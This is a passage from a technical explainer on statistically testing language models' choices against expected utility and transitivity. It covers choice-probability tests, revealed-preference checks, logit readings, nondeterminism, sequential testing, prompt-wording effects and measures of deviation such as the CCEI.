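A tester who looks only at which option the system picks more often doesn't need a precise noise model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call this the strong paired choice test. It requires p₁ to be at least one half if and only if p₂ is. Every logit maximiser satisfies it, because multiplying log-odds by 0.25 doesn't change their sign. So does every maximiser with random preferences or a constant error rate below one half. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the condition holds for a wide class of other noise models, provided the errors don't systematically favour one side.

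The pairs (p₁, p₂) that satisfy the condition fill two quarters of the square, whereas the pairs with p₁ = p₂ fill only its diagonal. If the true choice probabilities lie strictly inside the permitted region, the strong law implies that the observed shares eventually enter it and stay there as the number of queries grows, so a test that rejects only when the shares fall outside the region stops rejecting. For the logit maximiser with choice probabilities of 70% and 55%, the second share falls below one half about four times in ten thousand with 1,000 queries per problem, and less often with larger samples. The test also eventually stops rejecting the system with 62% and 60%.

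With unlimited queries, the test is still certain to reject any system outside the region, however close it is to the edge. A system with choice probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% violates the condition, and about two million queries per problem would usually be enough to show this. But a tester no longer has to expect nearly every system to fail.

Relaxing the test from the equality standard to the strong test roughly halves the number of experimental designs in which people show the common-ratio effect. By the strong test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41% of the 143 designs in the 2023 survey and the reverse effect in 7%. The survey paper itself, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reports the effect in 59.4% of the designs and the reverse in 10.5%. Kahneman and Tversky's original result clearly fails the strong test: 80% of their respondents chose the sure $3,000,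 but only 35% chose the $3,000 option in the second problem. A logit maximiser who chose the sure $3,000 80% of the time would choose the $3,000 option in the second problem 59% of the time, so logit noise around a single set of preferences can't explain this result.

A mixed population is harder to rule out. McGranaghan and colleagues consider a group in which some people prefer the $3,000 option in both problems and the rest prefer the $4,000 option in both. Each person picks their preferred option at least half the time, but error rates can differ between people and problems. Suppose the group is evenly split. Those who prefer the $3,000 option always pick it in the first problem but choose at random in the second. Those who prefer the $4,000 option choose at random in the first problem but always pick it in the second. The group then picks the $3,000 option 75% of the time in the first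 problem and 25% in the second, although everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility. When p₁ is above one half, p₂ can take any value at or above p₁ minus 50 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky's 80% and 35% fall within this range. A single AI system is less like a mixed population, unless its preferences vary between queries.

The mixed-population version is so flexible that a test of it has low power. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choosers who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people distort probabilities. With 100 choices per problem, the observed shares fell outside the mixed-population range in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the strong test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727.

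#### Transitivity with noise

Transitivity can also be stated in terms of choice probabilities. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) test language models against two such versions. One is weak stochastic transitivity. Write P(A, B) for the probability that a system picks A when offered A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half, then P(A, C) is at least one half. This holds for every triple if and only if some utility function gives the more frequently chosen option in each pair the higher number, and gives equal numbers to options chosen equally often.

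The other version allows the ranking to vary. On each query the system draws a complete, transitive ranking at random and chooses by it. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the probability of the last can't be less than the probability that the first two occur together. That gives the inequality

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

For up to five options, choice probabilities fit the model if and only if they satisfy inequalities of this form and the ordinary rules of probability. These choice probabilities form a solid with flat faces, called the random-utility polytope.

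Neither version implies the other. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.9 and P(A, C) is 0.6, weak stochastic transitivity holds, but the sum 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which violates the inequality. If the system picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each, the majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, but a mixture of transitive rankings can produce exactly these frequencies.

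Both permitted regions have interiors, and with three options they are large. In the cube of possible values for the three choice probabilities, weak stochastic transitivity holds in three quarters of the volume and the random-utility polytope fills two thirds. As queries accumulate, a pass becomes good evidence that a system is inside the region or very near its edge, because the test would eventually reject any system further out. But a system that chooses by tossing a fair coin is at the centre of the polytope, and it also satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and the strong paired choice test. Passing therefore can't show that a system prefers any option to another.

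The transitivity tests also cover only part of expected utility, because they don't involve the independence axiom. A prospect-theory chooser who assigns each gamble a fixed number and picks the gamble with the higher number can pass both tests perfectly. The strong paired choice test addresses independence, and a tester could extend it to a longer list of problems. The extended test would ask whether one utility function gives the more frequently chosen gamble the higher expected utility in every problem. With a finite list, this hypothesis still has an interior, because a utility function that creates no ties fixes only which option must win a majority in each problem. But the random-utility polytope loses its interior if the tester allows only expected-utility rankings, because every such ranking treats the two common-ratio problems alike, so p₁ must again equal p₂.

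One study can contain both kinds of hypothesis, exact equalities and inequalities. Yamin and colleagues ask a language model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, separately, for a diagnostic decision. If the stated probability is the belief that guides the decision, then once that probability is known, the patient's true condition should not help predict the decision. This is an exact equality, and a test with a large enough sample will detect even a slight dependence, so they also measure how much the true condition improves the prediction. They also test an inequality, that the chance of choosing one action over another moves in a single direction as the stated probability rises.

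### Checks that allow no error

Economists have another way to test utility maximisation, without choice probabilities or p-values. They give a person a series of budgets at different prices and check whether the purchases contradict one another. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A purchased bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person could have afforded the other at the time, and strictly so if the other would have cost less. GARP forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this kind of condition if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

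A system can fail an exact revealed-preference test with just two purchases. Suppose two goods cost $1 and $2, and a system with $10 buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. The prices then swap, and with another $10 it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $8, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The violation follows from these two purchases alone and involves no sampling error.

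Testing expected utility requires a stricter check than GARP, which allows any well-behaved utility function over bundles. Suppose the goods are securities that pay $1 per unit in one of two equally likely states. An expected-utility maximiser who dislikes risk gets less extra utility from each further dollar in a state. If u′(x) is the extra utility per dollar at a payout of x, the best portfolio makes the ratio of u′ in the first state to u′ in the second equal to the ratio of the securities' prices. Suppose a system buys 2 units of the first security and 3 of the second when the first costs three times as much as the second, and 1 and 4 units when it costs twice as much. The first purchase implies that u′(2)/u′(3) = 3 and the second that u′(1)/u′(4) = 2. But u′ falls as x rises, so u′(1)/u′(4) can't be smaller than u′(2)/u′(3). No risk-averse expected-utility maximiser could make both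 purchases, although they satisfy GARP.

More data also makes failure more likely here, because a violation stays in the dataset and each new budget can conflict with any earlier one, rather than because a standard error shrinks. Fifty budgets form 1,225 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a contradiction, a system would pass 1,000 pairs 37% of the time and 10,000 pairs about once in 22,000 attempts. Adding new budgets matters more than repeating old ones, because a system that always spends its whole budget can't violate GARP by giving different answers to the same budget, since both bundles cost the same.

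A noiseless maximiser passes at any sample size, but a constant-error maximiser, which occasionally picks a random point on its budget, will almost surely fail given enough budgets, even though it satisfies p₁ = p₂ exactly in a common-ratio pair. With few budgets, even random choices often pass if the budgets offer little chance of a contradiction. In Dembo and colleagues' experiment, 50 budgets were enough for every subject to fail the expected-utility version. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied GARP to 39 language models over up to 160 restricted menus each, and judged a strict pass or fail impractical because violations are so common.

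Hal Varian, and separately Larry Epstein and Adonis Yatchew, added an allowance for error in 1985. As Cherchye and colleagues describe it, both approaches assume that the consumer maximises utility perfectly, but that each recorded quantity contains an independent, normally distributed measurement error with variance σ². The tester finds the smallest changes to the recorded quantities that would make the data pass, measured by the sum of their squares, S. The true quantities pass, so S can't exceed the sum of the squared errors. That sum divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the tester rejects maximisation only if S/σ² exceeds the chi-squared critical value. With 50 budgets and three securities, the 5% critical value is about 180.

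The tester must know or guess σ to do this calculation, or can instead work out how large σ would have to be for the data to pass and ask whether errors of that size are plausible. Cherchye and colleagues add that the method assumes the same σ for every good, so the result can depend on the units of measurement. An AI system's answers are recorded exactly, so σ would have to describe variation in the choice itself. The null hypothesis would then be perfect maximisation plus one particular noise model, and the test's leniency would depend on the assumed size of the noise, not on how much the system loses through its mistakes.

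## What does unlimited querying of an AI system add?

A tester can ask an AI system the same question a million times, each in a fresh session, which no experiment on people allows. The tester could also use those queries to try different wordings or different gambles, and could check the results at any point. The proof that rejection becomes certain covers only repeated answers to a fixed pair of prompts. The other uses raise their own statistical problems, but collecting repeated answers is often the least informative way to use a large number of queries.

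### Reading a choice probability without sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the model must answer with the single token A or B, the log-odds of A against B are (u_A − u_B)/τ. Anyone who can see the logits can calculate the choice probability without sampling any answers.

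*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports such readings for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each prompt, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, asked for A or B only, and ended with the words "I choose Option". One pass through the network then gave the logits of both labels. They also showed each pair of portfolios with the labels swapped. Taking half the difference between the two log-odds removes any constant bias towards the first option.

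Suppose a reading like this gives log-odds of 0.490 for the $3,000 option in the first common-ratio problem and 0.405 in the second, which correspond to choice probabilities of 62% and 60%. Two passes through the network are then enough to show that p₁ and p₂ differ. A tester who only sees answers would need about 10,000 queries per problem for an 83% chance of detecting this gap. The reading has no sampling error, so the tester doesn't need a p-value to see that the exact null is false and by how much.

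Buchanan and Foster assumed that the log-odds are proportional to differences in expected utility, with a quadratic utility function. This accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' readings. They treated the remainder as misfit, because the same prompt always gives the same logits on their set-up. The exact specification is therefore false for all seven models, although another utility function might fit better.

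The softmax rule has the same form as the logit noise model, with logits in place of utilities. We therefore know the form of the randomness in a one-token answer, whereas experimenters on people have to assume it. This doesn't show that the logits are proportional to expected utilities. If they were proportional by the same factor in every prompt, log-odds of 0.490 in the first common-ratio problem would imply log-odds of 0.122 in the second, and so a p₂ of 53%. The system with 62% and 60% is close to satisfying p₁ = p₂ but far from satisfying the logit version of expected utility.

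Many closed models don't provide these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated queries. Buchanan and Foster gave each menu to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models between 20 and 50 times. When the choice probability is near 60%, the standard error of the estimate is 11 percentage points after 20 answers and 7 after 50. Google's model returned first-token probabilities, so a single query was enough for most of their checks.

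### Systems that always choose the same option

The gap between p₁ and p₂ depends on the temperature, which the tester usually sets. The table uses the same logits throughout and counts only the answers A and B.

| Temperature | p₁ | p₂ | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At temperature zero the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. In this example that token stands for the $3,000 option in both problems, so p₁ and p₂ are both exactly 1. The null hypothesis is true, and no number of repeated queries will reject it. The argument that exact equality has probability zero fails here because a deterministic chooser's probabilities are each 0 or 1, which leaves four possible pairs, and p₁ equals p₂ in two of them. One query per problem identifies the pair,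 so further queries add no information.

At every positive temperature, the same logits make the null false. Whether p₁ = p₂ holds therefore depends partly on the temperature, and a tester could get a pass by setting it to zero. That pass would show that the system ranks the two options the same way in both problems, but it would hide that the logits favour one option more strongly in one problem than in the other.

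#### Variation that remains at temperature zero

Commercial systems often give varying answers even at temperature zero. This happens because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes changes in this order to the size of the batch, the group of requests from many users that a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. An identical batch gives identical results, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

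The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes a test in which the lab's researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters. They received 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. A choice that the model states in its first token is much less likely to vary between runs than one at the end of a long answer. It can still change if the two options are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that differences in the last digit can then change which token scores highest.

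Rounding also affects the probabilities themselves. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each on four models, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01 percentage points across runs, while roughly 1% moved by as much as 5 points. Probabilities in the middle of the range moved most. A small change δ in the log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.24δ when p is 60% but only 0.01δ when p is 99%. Close choices between gambles have probabilities in this middle range. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an average standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in the top token's probability, for four models on a set of mathematics problems. Single readings of 60.1% and 60.0% therefore don't establish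 a difference unless the tester holds the hardware and the batch fixed.

Coarse rounding can make an exact null true. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a model stores logits of that size in BF16, every difference between them is a multiple of 0.125, so two problems can have exactly the same log-odds through rounding alone.

Engineers can remove the variation with programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one version, which slows the system by about a third on average and lets the user set a seed (the number that starts the random draw) for each request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the seed, which fixes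 the random draw, from the batch-independent programs, which fix the arithmetic. With both in place, repeating a prompt a million times with one seed produces a million copies of one answer, even at a positive temperature, so a test that treated the copies as independent would be badly wrong.

#### Systems that reason before they choose

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning that came before it, so the choice probability is an average over every chain r that the model might have written:

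P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) P(A | r)

There are too many possible chains to add up, so the tester has to sample them. If the final token's probability is visible, averaging P(A | r) over the sampled chains is at least as precise as counting how often the model answers A. The gain is small when the reasoning has almost determined the answer. Temperature zero is less reliable for these models because, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought.

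A one-token reading isn't a good substitute for repeated sampling. When Buchanan and Foster let four models explain their reasoning before answering, the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B fell by nearly half, and the bias towards the first option grew in three of the models and reversed direction in the fourth. Certifying a system that reasons in use therefore requires testing it while it reasons, which makes repeated sampling unavoidable.

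### Checking the data as they arrive

When queries are easy to run, it is tempting to look at a test's result and keep querying if it is inconclusive. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are equal and the tester checks at the 5% level after 100 queries per problem, then after each tenfold increase up to ten million. At least one of these six checks will wrongly reject equality with a probability of about 25%.

With no limit on the number of queries, the chance is 100%. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the test statistic Z strays when the null is true (and the answers vary at all):

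lim sup |Z| / √(2 ln ln n) = 1 almost surely

|Z| keeps returning to the neighbourhood of √(2 ln ln n), however large n becomes. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, |Z| eventually exceeds 1.96 or any other fixed cut-off. A tester who keeps querying until the test rejects will therefore almost surely reject a perfectly coherent system. But √(2 ln ln n) grows extremely slowly, from 2.1 at 10,000 queries to 2.5 at a billion. The rejection is also temporary, because |Z| falls back below the cut-off if the tester continues, whereas a gap between p₁ and p₂ leads to a rejection that lasts.

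Anytime-valid tests avoid this. One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis. In each round, the tester queries the system once with each problem and ignores the round if both answers are the same. In the remaining rounds, the system has picked the $3,000 option in exactly one of the problems. If p₁ = p₂, it is equally likely to be either one. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and, in each of these rounds, bets a fraction f of the current wealth on the first problem at even odds. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.

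Nobody can expect to make money betting on a fair coin, so if the null is true the expected wealth stays at $1. The wealth is an e-value, meaning a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, wealth built up through these bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 if the null is true. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every query and reject if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false rejection over the whole run, even if the run never ends.

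None of this protects a false point null from rejection. When the choice probabilities are 62% and 60%, the first problem wins 52.1% of the tosses. The best stake is then 4.2% of current wealth, and a typical tester who bets it goes from $1 to $20 in about 7,100 rounds. A tester who doesn't know the gap can divide the first dollar evenly among all possible stakes on either problem. The resulting wealth is a Bayes factor against the null, and it typically reaches $20 after about 17,300 rounds. Any nonzero gap biases the coin and makes the divided bet profitable in the long run, so an anytime-valid test still almost surely rejects every system that isn't exactly coherent on this pair, although it takes longer to do so.

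An anytime-valid test also protects only against false rejections. A tester who wants to issue a certificate can still stop early and report that the test hasn't rejected, and an anytime-valid test makes this easier because it is slower to reject. A confidence sequence shows how little such an early pass means, because its intervals are wide when there are few queries. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true gap, so the tester can stop at any time and report the latest one. For choice probabilities near 60%, the interval from the divided bet extends about 20 percentage points on either side of the estimate after 100 queries per problem, and about 0.3 points after a million.

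### More wordings of the same problem

All of these calculations concern one prompt for each problem. Andrews warns that a model may respond differently to the same formal problem when the wording changes, or even when the same words appear in a different order. He recommends writing several descriptions of each problem and treating any inconsistency between the responses to them as a violation.

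The wording of a question can have a large effect on the estimates. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings of their portfolio question on the open-weight models. The estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091 with the main wording, 0.0002 with a compact table and 0.0058 with more neutral sentences. The standard errors were 0.0004 or less because they measure only the uncertainty within one wording.

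Suppose that a tester writes 100 wordings of a common-ratio problem and collects 10,000 answers to each. This makes a million queries, but they don't contain a million independent pieces of information about how the system answers the problem in general. Two answers to the same wording share whatever is peculiar to that wording. If p_w is the choice probability with wording w and p̄ is its average over all wordings, the correlation between two answers to the same wording is

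ρ = Var(p_w) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If p̄ is 60%, a correlation of 0.05 means that choice probabilities have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across wordings. With k wordings and m answers to each, the equivalent number of independent queries is

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians, who meet the same problem when they interview several people from each household, call the denominator the design effect. For a million queries it is 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501, so the million answers give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

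| Answers per wording | Total queries with 100 wordings | Equivalent independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,963 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,996 |

The last column can't exceed k/ρ, which is 2,000 here, however many answers the tester collects per wording. Adding wordings raises the limit. Ten answers to each of 1,000 wordings are worth about 6,900 independent queries, more than three times as much as the million answers in the last row, with one hundredth as many answers. If the logits are visible, reading them once for each wording is as informative as collecting infinitely many answers, so 100 readings reach the limit of 2,000.

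A tester who ignores the correlation will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 22, the square root of 501. Suppose the average choice probability over all possible wordings is the same in both problems, and the tester draws a separate set of 100 wordings for each. A test that treats all the answers as independent will then reject the true null of equal averages about 93% of the time. Unlike the rejection of a false null, this rejection reflects only a difference between the two sets of wordings. *Minor Issues Escalated to Critical Levels in Large Samples* (2024) describes this kind of problem more generally, using simulations in which larger samples turned modest violations of a test's assumptions into wrong conclusions. Using the same wordings for both problems can help, because the gap between the problems may vary less across wordings than the choice probabilities do.

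The right sample size depends on the claim. For a claim about the average over these 100 prompts, the million answers count as a million, because the differences between the prompts are part of what the tester is describing. For a claim about prompts in general, they count as 2,000, and only if the wordings are a random sample from some wider collection. If another language model wrote the wordings, the claim extends only to the kind of wording that model tends to write.

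An average can also hide inconsistency. A system might favour the $3,000 option ten points more in the first problem than in the second under half the wordings, and ten points less under the other half. Its average gap is zero, so it would usually pass a test of the average. It would fail a test of each wording separately, and the individual gaps matter by Andrews's standard.

### More gambles

Neither repetition nor rewording shows how a system will choose between other gambles, so the tester needs new ones. Suppose the tester draws N menus at random from some fixed distribution and finds no violation in any of them. If a share v of the menus in that distribution produces violations, the chance of finding none is (1 − v)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

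v ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 10,000 menus the limit is about 0.03%. A system with that violation rate would commit about 300 violations in a million choices of the same kind. The limit is never zero, so finding no violations can't establish that v is exactly zero, though a single violation shows that it isn't.

The calculation assumes that the tester can recognise a violation. This is simple when a deterministic system chooses a plainly worse gamble. For a common-ratio pair, the tester draws both choices as one unit. If the system's answers vary, the tester has to query each pair often enough to tell which option the system favours in each choice.

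The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the menus. Buchanan and Foster measured how often the open-weight models picked the same position, first or second, after the two portfolios swapped places. The models never did so in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk (95% interval 0 to 0.3%). But they did so in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of those where the portfolios had nearly equal estimated utility. A tester who drew mostly menus where one portfolio was better in both respects would therefore find a low violation rate for any of these models.

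Even the direction of an estimate can depend on the menus. Qwen3-8B's estimated position bias was 0.30 in favour of the first option with menus that Buchanan and Foster chose for statistical efficiency, but about 0.99 in favour of the second with random menus from the same grid. Ten separate random draws all gave values between 0.92 and 1.06, so the random-menu estimate was highly repeatable even though it was specific to one way of drawing menus.

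If there are few enough possible menus, the tester can check them all and needs no confidence interval. Buchanan and Foster's grid contains 170 portfolios, which form 14,365 pairs. With visible logits, 28,730 readings would cover every pair in both orders. The tester could use the same readings to check all 804,440 sets of three portfolios for cycles. This would be a complete check for only one wording and one grid.

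Random sampling gives much weaker protection against someone who chooses menus to cause a violation. If one menu in a million exposes an inconsistency, 10,000 random menus have only a 1% chance of including it, but a trading partner who knows where to look can offer it every time. The money-pump argument is about this kind of opponent. Andrews suggests letting a second model propose new menus based on the first model's earlier answers, which could find rare violations far sooner than random sampling. If this search finds none, however, the formula for v doesn't apply, because the menus aren't a random sample from any fixed distribution. The tester can report how the search worked and how many menus it tried, but can't infer a violation rate from the result.

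## How can the size of a deviation from expected utility be measured?

An effect size measures how large a deviation is, rather than how strong the evidence for it is. As queries accumulate, a good effect size settles on a fixed value, while the p-value of a false null hypothesis keeps shrinking. Economists and statisticians have several such measures for departures from expected utility. These can differ even on which of two systems is closer to the theory, because some are based on wrong choices, some on wasted money and some on distorted prices.

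### Measures for choice frequencies

The simplest measure for a common-ratio pair is the gap p₁ − p₂. For the system with choice probabilities of 62% and 60%, the gap is two percentage points, so changing two of every hundred answers to one of the problems would make the frequencies equal. More queries only narrow the confidence interval around this figure. But the gap measures a deviation from expected utility only if noise affects both problems in the same way, which it doesn't for a logit maximiser.

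The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sets the rate at which p-values fall, can be adapted to any noise model and any number of problems. The tester finds the expected-utility maximiser, with the assumed kind of noise, whose choice probabilities are nearest to the system's, and reports the divergence between them. For the system with 62% and 60%, the divergence is 0.00042 if the nearest maximiser must satisfy p₁ = p₂, and 0.0092, about 22 times as large, if it must satisfy the logit equality. The divergence measures how easily a deviation can be detected, not how many choices it affects. A system with choice probabilities of 2% and 0% has the same two-point gap, but its divergence from p₁ = p₂ is about 33 times that of the system with 62% and 60%.

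The swaps index of Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester needs no noise model. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) describes the index as finding the preference ranking that requires the fewest changes to the observed choices. With two options per menu, this is the ranking that contradicts the smallest share of answers. For the system with 62% and 60%, that ranking puts the $3,000 option first in both problems and contradicts 39% of the answers. A system that tosses a coin scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the $3,000 option in the first problem and the $4,000 option in the second. The index therefore gives pure noise and a systematic violation of independence the same score.

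#### Helzner's sensitivity parameter

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a single number for how closely choices follow expected utility. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(αηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αηⱼ)

where ηᵢ is the option's subjective expected utility, calculated with the chooser's own probabilities when the problem doesn't state any. If α is 0, the system picks every option equally often. As α goes to infinity, the system always picks the option with the highest expected utility. This is the logit noise model again, with α in place of λ and the ends of the utility scale fixed.

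Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $3,000 a utility of 0.85 and $4,000 a utility of 1. The expected utilities in the first common-ratio problem are then 0.85 and 0.80. The system picks the better option 62% of the time with an α of 9.8, and 99.3% of the time with an α of 100. Helzner aims to separate this reliability from the system's beliefs and utilities. This works fairly well in his simulations, where choices under uncertainty gave sharp estimates of α but little information about beliefs and utilities individually.

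α doesn't measure whether expected utility is the right form at all. The system that always reverses its choice between the two problems has no randomness and violates independence every time. With the utilities above and equal numbers of queries, its best-fitting α is about 34. A true logit maximiser with an α of 34 would pick the $3,000 option 85% of the time in the first problem and 61% in the second, and its best-fitting α would also be 34. A tester who reports only α can't tell these systems apart, so the tester also needs to check the model's fit separately. Helzner acknowledges a similar limit in his model, which can't test for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, because it assumes that the chooser has none.

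The value of α also depends on the set-up. For one-token answers, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and therefore α. Helzner varied the temperature of two language models to check whether the method could detect changes in them. He supports comparing α only within one design, not using it to rank models by rationality.

### What an inconsistent purchase costs

When a system chooses bundles from budgets, its deviation can be measured in money. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Sydney Afriat introduced in the early 1970s, is the largest fraction of each budget that can be kept while all choices remain consistent with maximising some utility function. To calculate it, the tester picks a fraction e and counts a purchased bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the system spent. Lowering e leaves fewer comparisons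 and therefore fewer contradictions. The CCEI is the highest e at which no violation of GARP remains, or the upper limit of such values if there is no highest one.

The earlier system spent $10 on the bundle (2, 4), meaning 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, at prices of $1 and $2. When the prices swapped, it spent $10 on (4, 2). Each time, the other bundle would have cost $8. If e is above 0.8, the reduced budget is more than $8, so each choice implies a strict preference for the chosen bundle, and the two preferences contradict each other. If e is exactly 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, and the choices are consistent with indifference between the two, so the CCEI is 0.8.

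Removing one comparison is enough to remove a contradiction, so the CCEI depends on the comparison that can be removed with the smallest budget reduction. If the rejected bundle had cost $8 on the first occasion but $9.80 on the second, the CCEI would be 0.98.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) writes the index in a form that makes its meaning clearer:

1 − CCEI = min over U of [max over t of wₜ(U)]

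Here U is a utility function, and wₜ(U) is the share of budget t that the system wasted according to U, meaning the share it would have saved by buying the cheapest bundle that U ranks at least as high as the one it bought. For each utility function, the tester finds the purchase that wasted the largest share, then chooses the utility function that makes this largest share as small as possible. In the example, any utility function must rank one of (2, 4) and (4, 2) at least as high as the other, so at least one of the purchases wasted 20% or more.

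Measuring the cost of violations is more informative than counting them. In the portfolio experiment of Dembo and colleagues, the number of revealed-preference cycles per person was 7 at the median, 181,655 at the 90th percentile, and at least ten million at the 95th. The number of possible cycles grows so quickly with the number of choices that a few inconsistent purchases can belong to millions of them. The median CCEI was 0.968, which means that reducing the budgets by about 3% in the revealed-preference comparisons would be enough to remove the violations at the median.

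### From any utility function to expected utility

Like GARP, the CCEI allows any well-behaved utility function, so it can miss failures of expected utility. Suppose the two goods are securities that pay $1 per unit in one of two equally likely states, and the system makes only the first purchase, (2, 4) at prices of $1 and $2. There is no other purchase for this one to be inconsistent with, so the system passes GARP and its CCEI is 1.

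But the purchase is clearly a mistake. It gives the system a 50% chance of $2 and a 50% chance of $4, and the bundle (4, 2) gives the same gamble for $8. With the $2 left over, the system could buy another two-thirds of a unit of each security and raise both possible payoffs. The chosen portfolio is first-order stochastically dominated, which means that another affordable portfolio offers at least as high a chance of exceeding every amount and a higher chance of exceeding some. If the utility function must respect dominance, it has to rank (2, 4) and (4, 2) equally, so the purchase wasted at least 20% of the budget and scores at most 0.8. It scores exactly 0.8, because (4, 2) is the best $8 portfolio for an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility.

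Polisson, Quah and Renou developed a method in 2020 that extends the CCEI in this way. It produces three scores on one scale. The first is the ordinary CCEI. The second, the dominance score, allows only utility functions that respect dominance. The third, the expected-utility score, allows only those of the expected-utility form. Each class of functions contains the next, so

1 ≥ CCEI ≥ dominance score ≥ expected-utility score

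The method calculates the third score on a finite grid of payoffs built from the data, so it doesn't have to search over the utilities of infinitely many possible payoffs. The choices are consistent with expected utility if and only if some assignment of utilities to the grid's payoffs makes every purchase the best one on the grid. A computer can check this by solving a finite set of linear inequalities.

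Dembo and colleagues calculated all three scores for the 168 students in their experiment.

| Score | Exactly 1 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 16.1% of subjects | 63.1% |
| Dominance score | none | 28.0% |
| Expected-utility score | none | 16.1% |

The largest drop in the score comes from ruling out dominated choices, and for 38.7% of subjects the last two scores were identical. So a tester who finds that an AI system has an expected-utility score of 0.85 would want to check the other two scores before attributing the deviation to a failure of the independence axiom.

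A system can also score high because the budgets make the test easy. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but never violated dominance. Just over 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with 50 three-state budgets, and more than 80% did with two states. So in a two-state experiment, an expected-utility score of 0.9 is weak evidence that a system does more than avoid dominated choices.

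### The dispute over the CCEI

In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) finds the index hard to interpret, questions the common reading of it as wasted income, and shows that, of two people, the one with less stable preferences can get the better score.

To illustrate the last objection, suppose a system spends its whole $10 on the first good when the prices are $1.02 and $1, and its whole $10 on the second when the prices are $1 and $1.02. Its CCEI is 0.98 because each rejected bundle would have cost only 2% less, even though its tastes seem to have reversed completely. The system that moved between (2, 4) and (4, 2) changed its purchases much less, but its CCEI is 0.8 because the prices differed by a factor of two. The score therefore depends partly on the prices the tester chose.

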